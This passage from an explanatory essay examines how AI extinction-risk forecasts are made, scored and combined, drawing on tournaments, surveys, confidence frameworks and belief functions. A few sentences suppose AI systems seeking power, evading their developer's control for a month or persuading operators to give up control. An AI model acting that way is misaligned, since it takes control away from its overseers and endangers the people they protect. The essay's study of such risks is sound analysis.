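Under the logarithmic rule, the variance and the loss are both about ε²/4, and the same steps give 10.8/ε², or 108,000 questions. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1 percent, F and G need only a hundredth as many.

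| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, constants left out | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| The same for F and G | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| The same, and all below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

These last figures are approximate, because only about five in a thousand events with probabilities below 1 percent would happen, and the bell curve behind the 1.645 is a rough guide with so few. Still, a large forecasting project could ask a thousand questions about rare events, such as bank failures, coups and earthquakes in many countries, and use the results to detect a habit of overestimating them.

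Narayanan and Kapoor are right that G's overstatement of very small risks won't show up in an overall track record. Suppose F is wrong by 0.06 percentage points on every question. Under the Brier rule, that error adds as much to F's penalty as the floor adds to G's, and no real forecaster is nearly that accurate. G could therefore easily have the better record and still overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

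They also argue that uncertain forecasters have a reason to report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic penalty for a probability that is too low can be enormous. But if a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million, her best report under either rule is the average, about 0.5 percent. That is half the top of her range and about 5,000 times the bottom, but it is the probability she should assign if she gives both possibilities equal weight, so she isn't exaggerating.

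A harder problem is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that you wouldn't believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections if she announced that aliens would land within a year, because the subjects are too different. A thousand questions about banks and earthquakes could show that a forecaster handles small probabilities well, but not whether AI extinction deserves a small probability, which is what people disagree about.

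Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how an impact's energy relates to its frequency, so they can extend the pattern to estimate the frequency of impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows of a similar relationship between small AI accidents and the loss of human control.

### What rounding costs

When forecasters do get regular feedback, their fine distinctions between probabilities carry information. Friedman, Baker, Mellers, Tetlock and Zeckhauser tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), with 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the forecasts to coarser values, including ones that match intelligence analysts' verbal scales, consistently made them less accurate. The loss of accuracy was not due only to very high or very low probabilities or to questions with short deadlines.

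If the extra digits had been noise, rounding them away should not have reduced accuracy. The loss per forecast is small, however. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, rounding raises the expected Brier score by the square of the change in the forecast. Moving every forecast to the middle of one of seven equal bands raises the score by about 0.0017 on average, and rounding 16.2 percent to 16 raises it by 0.000004. Even if the survey's mean were as good as the tournament forecasts, its decimal place would add almost no accuracy.

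The tournament's forecasters also answered many questions, saw how each turned out and could learn from their scores. Most experts get no such training, and Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of nearly 2,000 national security officials, shows how overconfident people can be without it. Statements that the officials considered 90 percent likely to be true were true less than 60 percent of the time.

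Practised forecasters can tell a 60 percent chance from a 70 percent chance, but an official who writes 90 percent may convey little more than "probably". AI researchers who answer one survey question about extinction are much more like the officials than the tournament's forecasters, because they have no earlier scores to learn from.

Some of the forecasters' mistakes can be found before the outcome is known. Grace and colleagues asked half the participants how likely a milestone was within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The probability can't fall as the period gets longer, but 206 participants gave at least one set of answers in which it fell. Grace and colleagues removed those answers, about 3 percent of the total for questions about dates. A similar check on the extinction question would need at least two related questions per person, but each participant got only one of the three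 versions.

### Paying people to predict each other

Forecasters can't wait until 2100 to be scored, so the tournament's organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other forecasters will say. If everyone else is trying hard to find the right answer, the best way to predict their answers may be to try hard too.

The method has worked where researchers could check it. In forecasts of the effects of COVID-19 policies, for example, it produced results as good as those from ordinary scoring. But AI as Normal Technology explains that the method assumes both that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what the others will say.

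Both are doubtful for AI extinction. Months of argument in the tournament changed few minds, so effort may not move participants towards a common answer. Guessing is also easier now that the institute has published the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent. A participant in a second tournament who privately believed 10 percent could expect a better reward for writing something near 0.38 percent. If most people did this, the estimates would move closer together and look more reliable, though nobody had learned anything about AI.

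Reciprocal scoring also can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If all the forecasters overstate the risk tenfold, whoever most accurately predicts the others' inflated estimates gets the best score. Unlike an ordinary survey, the method gives people a reason to take the question seriously, but a good score is evidence only that a forecaster predicted other people's opinions well.

### The tournament's first results

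The tournament also had questions with near deadlines, and by mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

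Neither did better, though, than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so these assumptions were hard to beat. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the assumption that trends would continue.

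The biggest surprises were about AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
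| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. Any single row favours the experts by a factor of only two to four. Multiplying the four ratios would make the results about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but only if the rows were independent, and the same improvement in language models lies behind all of them. The superforecasters' four misses are better read as one error, about the speed of progress.

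On the climate questions, by contrast, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Experts had predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' accuracy on AI may reflect a tendency to expect more of the technologies they work on, rather than an especially good understanding of AI.

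The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose extinction estimates to trust, but it found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about the risk. The test was weak, because 38 questions are too few to rank individual forecasters very precisely, and only some of the questions were about AI. It could have missed a modest connection between accuracy and concern.

Even a strong result would leave much of the argument untested. A forecaster who underestimated AI's scores in mathematics should probably expect powerful AI sooner, but could still be right that people will keep such systems under control, which none of the four tests measures.

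More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.

### The 2023 survey's milestones

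Grace and colleagues also asked the researchers behind the 16.2 percent figure when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, and the dates they forecast have started to arrive. Each task received about 250 estimates. A task counts as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not it chooses to. The combined forecasts gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

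The forecasts for narrow tasks in an earlier round of the survey, from 2016, held up fairly well. Levermore (2023) judged that ten milestones had been reached, while the researchers' answers implied nine. Shifting all the forecasts earlier or later by a factor of 1.5 would have made them less accurate. But the forecasts' Brier score was 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. The researchers seem to have been right about the overall pace and much less sure about which tasks would come first.

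By late 2026 AI was far ahead of the 2023 forecasts in mathematics. The researchers had considered solving a long-unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the hardest of the 39 tasks, and had given AI an even chance of doing it by 2050. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians used several computer programs to verify all 17 million lines the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

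Whether the milestone has been reached depends on its wording. The full question required AI to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans". According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards certain approaches. His proof therefore does not strictly qualify, but Claude made advances beyond his own command of some of the mathematics, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The survey also asked what a laboratory could do within a year, and one that had come this far with a single mathematician's guidance could probably soon manage without it.

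Other milestones have similar catches in their wording:

| Task | Even chance by | What the wording requires | Nearest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem | 2050 | No further human input | Riemann hypothesis, 2026, with a mathematician steering |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2045 | AI does so "routinely and autonomously" and also comes up with the theorems | The same proof, though people had posed the problem in 1859 |
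| Win the Putnam competition | 2033 at the latest | AI matches the best human entrants | Gold-medal level at a different contest, the Olympiad, 2025 |
| Write best-selling fiction | about 2030 | A story "good enough" for the New York Times list | Hard to judge unless a book gets there |

AI Impacts gives the date for fiction, and the expected wait had fallen by more than half since the previous survey. On these results alone, a strict reader could count none of the four as reached, and a generous reader could count the first three. If the first has been reached, its forecast was more than 20 years too late. That would not prove the forecast unreasonable, since an even chance by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026. If that chance had risen evenly from zero, it would have been about 6 percent after three years.

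Forecasts with looser wording are easier to score. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. Alpöge's proof clearly meets that description. The forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the score doesn't reflect how early the event came. Spread evenly over the 15 years, the 60 percent would imply only about a 4 percent chance by the end of 2026.

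Making a question easy to settle can also make its answer less important. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96 percent but consider the definition too weak for the forecast to be of much use to policymakers. They do accept that a good record on milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting other milestones.

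The most useful milestones for testing extinction forecasts would be events closer to the catastrophe. One of Carlsmith's six steps is that AI systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. He considered this much more likely than the superforecasters did, and people could observe such an event and survive it. Smaller versions, such as an AI system evading its developer's control for a month, would happen sooner if the danger is real. Forecasters who disagree about extinction could start giving probabilities for them now.

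## What a single number leaves out

Two people can both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 16 percent for very different reasons. One has studied the arguments for years and doubts that further reading will change her mind. The other has just come across the question in a survey and typed a figure that felt about right. Their answers count equally in the survey's mean, and a reader who sees only the number can't tell which of them gave it.

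Two people can give an event the same probability but revise it differently after seeing the same evidence. Suppose Ruth knows that her urn contains 16 white balls and 84 black ones. Tom knows only that someone tossed a fair coin to decide whether 1 percent or 31 percent of the balls in his urn would be white. Both should give white a 16 percent chance on the first draw. If each draws a white ball and puts it back, Ruth's probability for the next draw is still 16 percent, but Tom's rises to 30 percent, because his urn is almost certainly the kind with 31 percent white balls. If he had drawn a black ball, his probability would have fallen to 13 percent.

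Ruth's 16 percent is more resilient than Tom's, meaning she should expect new evidence to move it less. But low resilience doesn't justify raising or lowering a probability. Tom has a 16 percent chance of moving to 30 percent and an 84 percent chance of moving to 13 percent, which average to about 16 percent. If he expected to end up higher on average, he should already have raised his probability.

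In his 1921 book on probability, the economist John Maynard Keynes made a related distinction between the probability of a claim and the weight of the evidence, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. If nobody has tested a coin and every possible bias is equally likely, the chance of heads is 50 percent. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, it is still 50 percent, but with far more evidence behind it. If the next three tosses all land heads, the probability rises to only 50.1 percent, whereas three heads from the untested coin would have raised it to 80 percent.

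A single number can come from somebody who has no idea of the order of magnitude. A forecaster might spread her confidence evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in 10 billion to 100 percent, so that she finds a risk between one in 10 billion and one in a billion as plausible as a risk between 10 and 100 percent. Her average would be 4.3 percent, close to the AI researchers' median of 5 percent. Yet she would see an even chance that the true risk is below one in 100,000, and nearly all of the 4.3 percent would come from the range between 10 and 100 percent. Extending the scale down by another ten powers of ten would lower her average to 2.2 percent.

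Also in 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases like roulette, where people can calculate the odds, and used "uncertainty" for situations too poorly understood for that. The Cosmos Institute complains that P(doom) makes Knight's uncertainty look like risk. The usual reply is that people can always state a degree of belief. Both points seem right. The forecaster with ten ranges can state a probability, but it will mislead people who take it for the kind of number an insurer calculates.

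### Three parts of confidence

Intelligence analysts often attach a "confidence level" to a judgement to show how well founded it is. In 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that this could have meant either that the claim was 90 percent likely to be true or that most analysts agreed it was more likely than not. They propose dividing confidence into three parts, which also apply to the survey of AI researchers.

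| Part of confidence | What it measures | The researchers' 16.2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of available evidence | How far the judgement rests on facts about the case instead of prior assumptions | Low: there are no past cases, and the survey did not ask for reasons |
| Range of reasonable opinion | How widely sensible people could differ | Wide: the middle 90 percent of answers run from 0 to 70 percent |
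| Responsiveness to new information | How much further study would change the judgement in the time available | Unclear: months of debate barely moved the tournament's participants, but an hour's event moved the Harvard audience's mean by six points |

A doctor may conclude that a patient very probably doesn't have a rare disease because hardly anyone has it, or because many tests found no sign of it. The probability may be the same, but only the tests provide evidence about this patient. An estimate of AI risk that starts from the record of earlier technologies is more like the conclusion based on rarity. It may well be correct, but it depends heavily on the assumption that AI resembles those technologies.

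A presidential decision shows why a judgement's likelihood and the confidence behind it matter separately. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told George W. Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But he could give the judgement only "low confidence", because analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. The reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so there was time to learn more.

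In 2011 Barack Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95 percent, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60. Officials were less certain than in the Syrian case and had weaker evidence, but by that spring they had run out of practical ways to improve it, and bin Laden might have left while they waited. Obama ordered the raid. Probability alone would have been a reason to act in the Syrian case rather than in this one.

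Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials respond to all three parts of confidence. They gave 223 national security professionals at the National War College short scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist threat to air travel. Each scenario gave a probability and one sentence on the three parts, all of which varied at random. Every part affected at least two of the four ratings. The effect of evidence quality on support for acting was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but evidence quality did affect how hard participants thought the action would be to defend in public.

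Participants supported waiting most when analysts said that more study could change their assessment. Support then averaged 5.2 or 5.3 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the analysts disagreed with each other. Disagreement made a difference when the analysts said more study would change little. In that case, support was 5.0 if they disagreed and 4.3 if they agreed.

In a second study, 1,000 people recruited online made ten political forecasts each and rated all three parts of confidence for every forecast. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time, and the differences followed a pattern. When forecasting Hillary Clinton's chance of becoming president, for example, they said that their evidence was unusually good and that they were unlikely to change their minds, but also that the range of reasonable opinion was unusually wide. These people had no special training,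 so AI researchers could presumably rate their own forecasts in the same way. The researchers' ratings might still be wrong, because the study showed only that people can tell the three parts apart, not that they judge them accurately.

### How climate scientists report uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, formally separates confidence from probability. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Authors can use these two ratings to derive a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Likelihood has its own scale, on which "unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 33 percent and "very unlikely" means 0 to 10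 percent.

The previous guidance, from 2005, defined the confidence levels numerically. The 2010 version dropped those definitions and warns readers not to interpret confidence as a probability. Authors should normally assign a likelihood to an event only when they have high or very high confidence in it. If the processes behind an outcome are poorly known, they should not assign even a confidence level, and should instead describe the evidence and agreement and explain what the outcome depends on. They also may not use "about as likely as not", which covers 33 to 66 percent, to express a lack of knowledge. Under that rule, respondents to the AI survey could not answer 50 percent to mean "I have no idea".

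Under these rules, an assessment of AI extinction would probably report "limited evidence, low agreement" and no probability, because hardly anyone could claim high confidence in the number. Coming from a survey would not disqualify it, since Mastrandrea and colleagues accept expert elicitation as a basis for likelihoods.

Without a number, a minister who reads "limited evidence, low agreement" can't tell whether the experts have one in a million in mind or one in five, and these call for very different responses. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly address this by asking authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe effects, in numbers where possible and in words otherwise. They also suggest rating a cause and its effect separately. Experts assessing AI could then express low confidence about whether systems will escape human control, and higher confidence about how much damage escaped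 systems could do.

The system is also hard to use outside physical climate science. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, find it challenging to apply to research on whether climate policies work. Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend at least as much on how governments and companies will behave.

### Ranges of probability

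A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses this example to introduce a view that he goes on to reject. On that view, which the philosopher James Joyce and many others hold, no exact number is the right answer. Their argument has three premises:

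1. A person's credences should reflect her evidence.
2. Some evidence is too thin or ambiguous to favour one exact probability, say 54 percent, over others such as 18 or 91.
3. A person who picks an exact probability anyway claims something that her evidence does not support.

She should therefore hold an imprecise probability, a range or set containing every probability that the evidence doesn't rule out. For the toothpaste, this might be everything from 10 to 80 percent. A better brain or a faster computer wouldn't help her narrow the range, because the evidence itself is unspecific. Mahtani finds versions of this idea in many works, including Keynes's 1921 book. Keynes later wrote that for questions like the price of copper in twenty years, people have "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

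A set of probabilities can show the weight of evidence, which a single number can't. The set is a narrow band around 50 percent for the coin tossed 1,000 times, but it might run from 5 to 95 percent for the untested coin.

The standard rule for new evidence is to update every probability in the set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains. This doesn't always narrow the range. Suppose someone adopts Carlsmith's range of 1 to 40 percent and then sees a warning sign that is nine times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The range becomes 8 to 86 percent, about twice as wide as before. If she instead starts with every probability between 0 and 1, no such evidence will ever move either end. She has to exclude some probabilities before she can learn anything, and deciding which to exclude takes the kind of judgement that using a set was supposed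 to avoid.

### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga objects that nobody can explain how a person should act on such a set. Let H be any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. You are about to receive two offers, one straight after the other:

| | If H is true | If H is false | Worth accepting if your probability for H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | Below 60% |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | Above 40% |
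| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 | Anything |

You know in advance that both bets will be offered, you care only about money, and your opinion of H will not change between them. Elga's main premise is that if you are perfectly rational, you will accept at least one bet, since taking both guarantees you $5 more than taking neither. Anyone with a single probability for H will accept at least one, because every probability is below 60 percent or above 40 percent.

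Suppose your probability for H is a range from 10 to 80 percent. The expected value of Bet A then runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Under the natural rule, you may accept or refuse either bet, so you may refuse both and give up the certain $5 you would gain by accepting both.

Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and finds a fault in each. One rule is to bet according to the midpoint of your range, 45 percent. You would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and if the evidence can justify that price, it can presumably justify a probability of 45 percent. Another rule is that your range shrinks when you act, so that refusing Bet A leaves you with 60 to 80 percent and makes Bet B attractive. Under this rule, someone who puts on a raincoat becomes more confident of rain, although her choice of coat is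 no evidence about the weather.

The remaining rules allow someone to refuse either bet but not both. One such rule would require anyone who turns down Bet A to plan to accept Bet B. Another would make it irrational to refuse the second bet after refusing the first. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. When she considers Bet B, she can win or lose the same amounts whether or not anyone offered her Bet A first. He concludes that rationality can't require her to accept Bet B in one case and let her refuse it in the other.

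Some defenders of imprecise probabilities reject Elga's main premise. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. Elga admits he has no further argument against this, and asks readers to imagine the case vividly and agree with him. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also considers Elga's argument inadequate.

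A person who knows that both bets are coming can compare the possible sequences of choices before the first offer. She doesn't need a probability for H to see that refusing both bets is worse than accepting both, so she can decide in advance not to refuse both and stick to that decision. Elga would say that once the offer of Bet A has passed, she has no reason to stick to it. Whether he is right depends on whether earlier plans can bind a rational person, and philosophers disagree about that for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

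Even if Elga is right, his conclusion gives little support to any particular estimate of AI risk. He argues that each person's probability should be exact, but leaves open whether two people with the same evidence may hold different ones. Someone who accepts his argument could still put the risk at 0.38, 5 or 16.2 percent.

There are also practical reasons to prefer exact numbers. The Brier and logarithmic scores reward forecasters for stating what they believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities, so a tournament that accepted sets of probabilities as answers could not reward honesty in the same way. Someone with a wide range may also be unable to decide what to do. If a policy looks good at 40 percent and bad at 1 percent, a range that covers both doesn't settle whether to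 adopt it. In July 2026 a forum post also called *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* linked to Elga's paper and added an AI-written summary. Its writer agrees with Elga, and so is not concerned about an argument that relies on imprecise probabilities to conclude that altruists never have an impartial reason to prefer one action to another.

### An exact number with its resilience

As a compromise, a researcher could keep the exact number and report its resilience separately, as in "16 percent, but after a month's study I'd expect to be somewhere between 5 and 40". This is more informative than "about 15" or "fairly unlikely", because vague wording doesn't show whether the evidence is thin or the speaker just didn't bother to be exact.

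Before the Abbottabad raid, Obama heard estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranging from 30 or 40 percent up to 95, and he found the discussion confusing, even misleading. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that such a range can always be condensed into one point estimate. Their later work on confidence addresses what that estimate leaves out, since it doesn't show how much the advisers disagreed or whether another month of surveillance would have helped.

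Joyce could object that 16 percent is still arbitrary if the evidence is equally compatible with 12 or 20. The bounds of 5 and 40 are guesses as well. But a person with an imprecise probability has the same problem at the edges of her set, where she must justify including 10 percent but not 9. The compromise at least allows scoring and ordinary arithmetic. It can also be checked to some extent, because someone who says a month's study would hardly change her estimate can study for a month and see whether it does.

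Carlsmith came close to this format when he called his 5 percent "highly-unstable". Readers who saw that warning had less reason to be surprised when he later doubled the figure than readers who saw only the number.

### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that probability handles randomness (aleatoric uncertainty) well, but that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). He recommends adding two quantities to probability, both from the theory of evidence that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

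Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn gives three answers to the question of how far to expect a star:

| Quantity | Reasoning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Only one face certainly has a star | 1/6, or 17% |
| Probability | One in three of the faces you have seen has a star | 1/3, or 33% |
| Plausibility | Only two faces certainly have no star, so four could have one | 4/6, or 67% |

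Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them, here three faces out of six, is ignorance. If you saw every face of the die, Belief and Plausibility would be equal.

This differs from ordinary probability. Suppose a witness in court, Mrs Peacock, who is 80 percent reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury then has 80 percent Belief in his guilt, but not 20 percent Belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, her accusation isn't evidence either way.

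Lohn summarises an expert's view in a triplet of certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calculates probability from the first two values alone:

p = C / (C + N)

Very different triplets can give the same probability. An expert at [0.25, 0.75, 0] knows everything relevant and thinks catastrophe has a 25 percent chance. An expert at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing, but the formula also gives her a probability of 25 percent. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second.

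Lohn applies this to the sceptics and concerned participants, who estimated the probability of AI extinction at 0.1 and 25 percent respectively. The sceptics might be at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. He offers this as a mathematical possibility. The groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs also differed. The concerned group was impressed by cases in which more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

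### Two experts at 15 and 20 percent

The theory also has rules for combining experts' judgments. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident in catastrophe. Before combining their judgments, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85 and 80 percent mean.

If the remaining 0.85 and 0.8 are ignorance, the triplets of belief, disbelief and ignorance are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so the combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.32 is belief in catastrophe, which is higher than either expert's own figure.

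If they are certainty of safety, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the experts conflict:

- both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both point to safety: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to 1, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Lohn also considers an analyst who treats each expert as 30 percent reliable and assigns the other 70 percent to ignorance.

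| What the remaining 85 and 80 percent mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of safety | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of safety, with experts 30 percent reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of safety, with experts 30 percent reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

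The same two opinions have produced Beliefs that differ by a factor of ten. Most of the difference comes from how the analyst interprets the experts' answers, so anyone who applied the method to existing survey data would largely be choosing the result. This is less of a problem if the experts supply their own triplets.

As Lohn notes, Bayes' theorem also gives Dempster's 0.042. That agreement assumes a starting point of 50 percent, which makes the experts' answers of 15 and 20 percent both evidence of safety. If the experts had started from 1 percent, the same answers would both be evidence of danger, and Bayes' theorem would combine them into 81 percent. Extremizing depends on a starting point in the same way, and Dempster's rule doesn't remove that dependence.

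Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If twenty experts each assign 15 percent to extinction and leave the other 85 percent unassigned, their combined Belief in extinction is 96 percent. If they instead assign the 85 percent to safety, Dempster's rule gives less than one in a quadrillion. Neither figure is a sensible summary of the views of twenty AI researchers who have read the same papers. For experts who share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which keeps the result between the lowest and highest individual estimates.

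### From a triplet back to a probability

Lohn's formula for probability ignores I, which causes problems when ignorance is large. The expert at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has a probability of 25 percent only because she has three times as much evidence against catastrophe as for it, though she has very little of either. If C rose from 0.001 to 0.003, her probability would double to 50 percent, though she would still know almost nothing. For someone who knows nothing, at [0, 0, 1], the formula divides zero by zero.

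Another natural rule is to split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes:

p = C + I / 2

Splitting the ignorance equally gives the same expert 49.9 percent. It also changes the probability of a star from 33 to 42 percent, because each unseen face now has an even chance of being a star instead of being assumed to resemble the faces you have seen. Lohn's example of agreement between sceptics and concerned participants also depends on this choice. With an equal split, his two triplets give 25 and 50 percent, so a 250-fold disagreement becomes a twofold one.

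Neither rule is correct in general. Each rests on a different assumption about what lies behind the ignorance. A forecaster has to make an assumption of this kind whenever she turns thin evidence into a single probability. The triplet is useful because it separates that assumption from the evidence, but it can't show which assumption is right.

Lohn acknowledges that the method's various rules for combining evidence give different answers, that none is always best and that some lead to paradoxes. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent sure of meningitis and another is 99 percent sure of concussion, while each allows a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule for combining evidence discards the conflicting diagnoses and treats the tumour as certain.

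Lohn does not promise that Belief and Plausibility will be more accurate than probabilities. All three are "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and analysts have had much more practice with probabilities. He thinks probability may turn out to be the best tool, and he wants people to choose it on its merits.

Citing Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and frequent critic of the theory, Lohn warns against treating Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, because combining conflicting evidence can make that interpretation fail. The experts at 15 and 20 percent show a similar difficulty even without conflict. If their remaining confidence is ignorance, each allows that the probability of catastrophe could be 25 percent, yet the combined lower bound would be 32 percent. Pearl nevertheless grants that the two quantities "offer a rich language for describing the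 evidence gathered". That is a good reason to ask experts for triplets, but a much weaker reason to multiply them together.

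## Using the numbers in policy

A government that is considering restrictions on AI development can take estimates of extinction risk into account or ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor think it should ignore them. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they accept extinction forecasting as an academic activity and allow that it may help companies make private decisions. They object to governments relying on the numbers, and their argument has four steps:

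1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and it should not rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. If the justification depends on a probability, someone has to show where the probability comes from. It could come from a reference class of past cases, a theory of how the event happens, or a forecaster with a tested record.
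3. Estimates of AI extinction have none of these.
4. Governments should therefore not restrict AI development because of such estimates.

Car insurers base their estimates on a reference class, the accident records of similar drivers. An estimate can also rest on a theory. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons behind the estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and found nothing comparable. For example, some forecasters thought AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to give up control, while others thought it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

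Suppose a government wants to ban the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify. Companies and users hurt by the ban can fairly ask why, and "experts say 5 percent" is a poor answer if the experts can't explain how they reached that number. Governments sometimes act on judgements like this, as when Obama ordered the Abbottabad raid although his advisers' estimates varied widely. But his analysts could show him their evidence about the compound, and the raid didn't limit what Americans could do at home.

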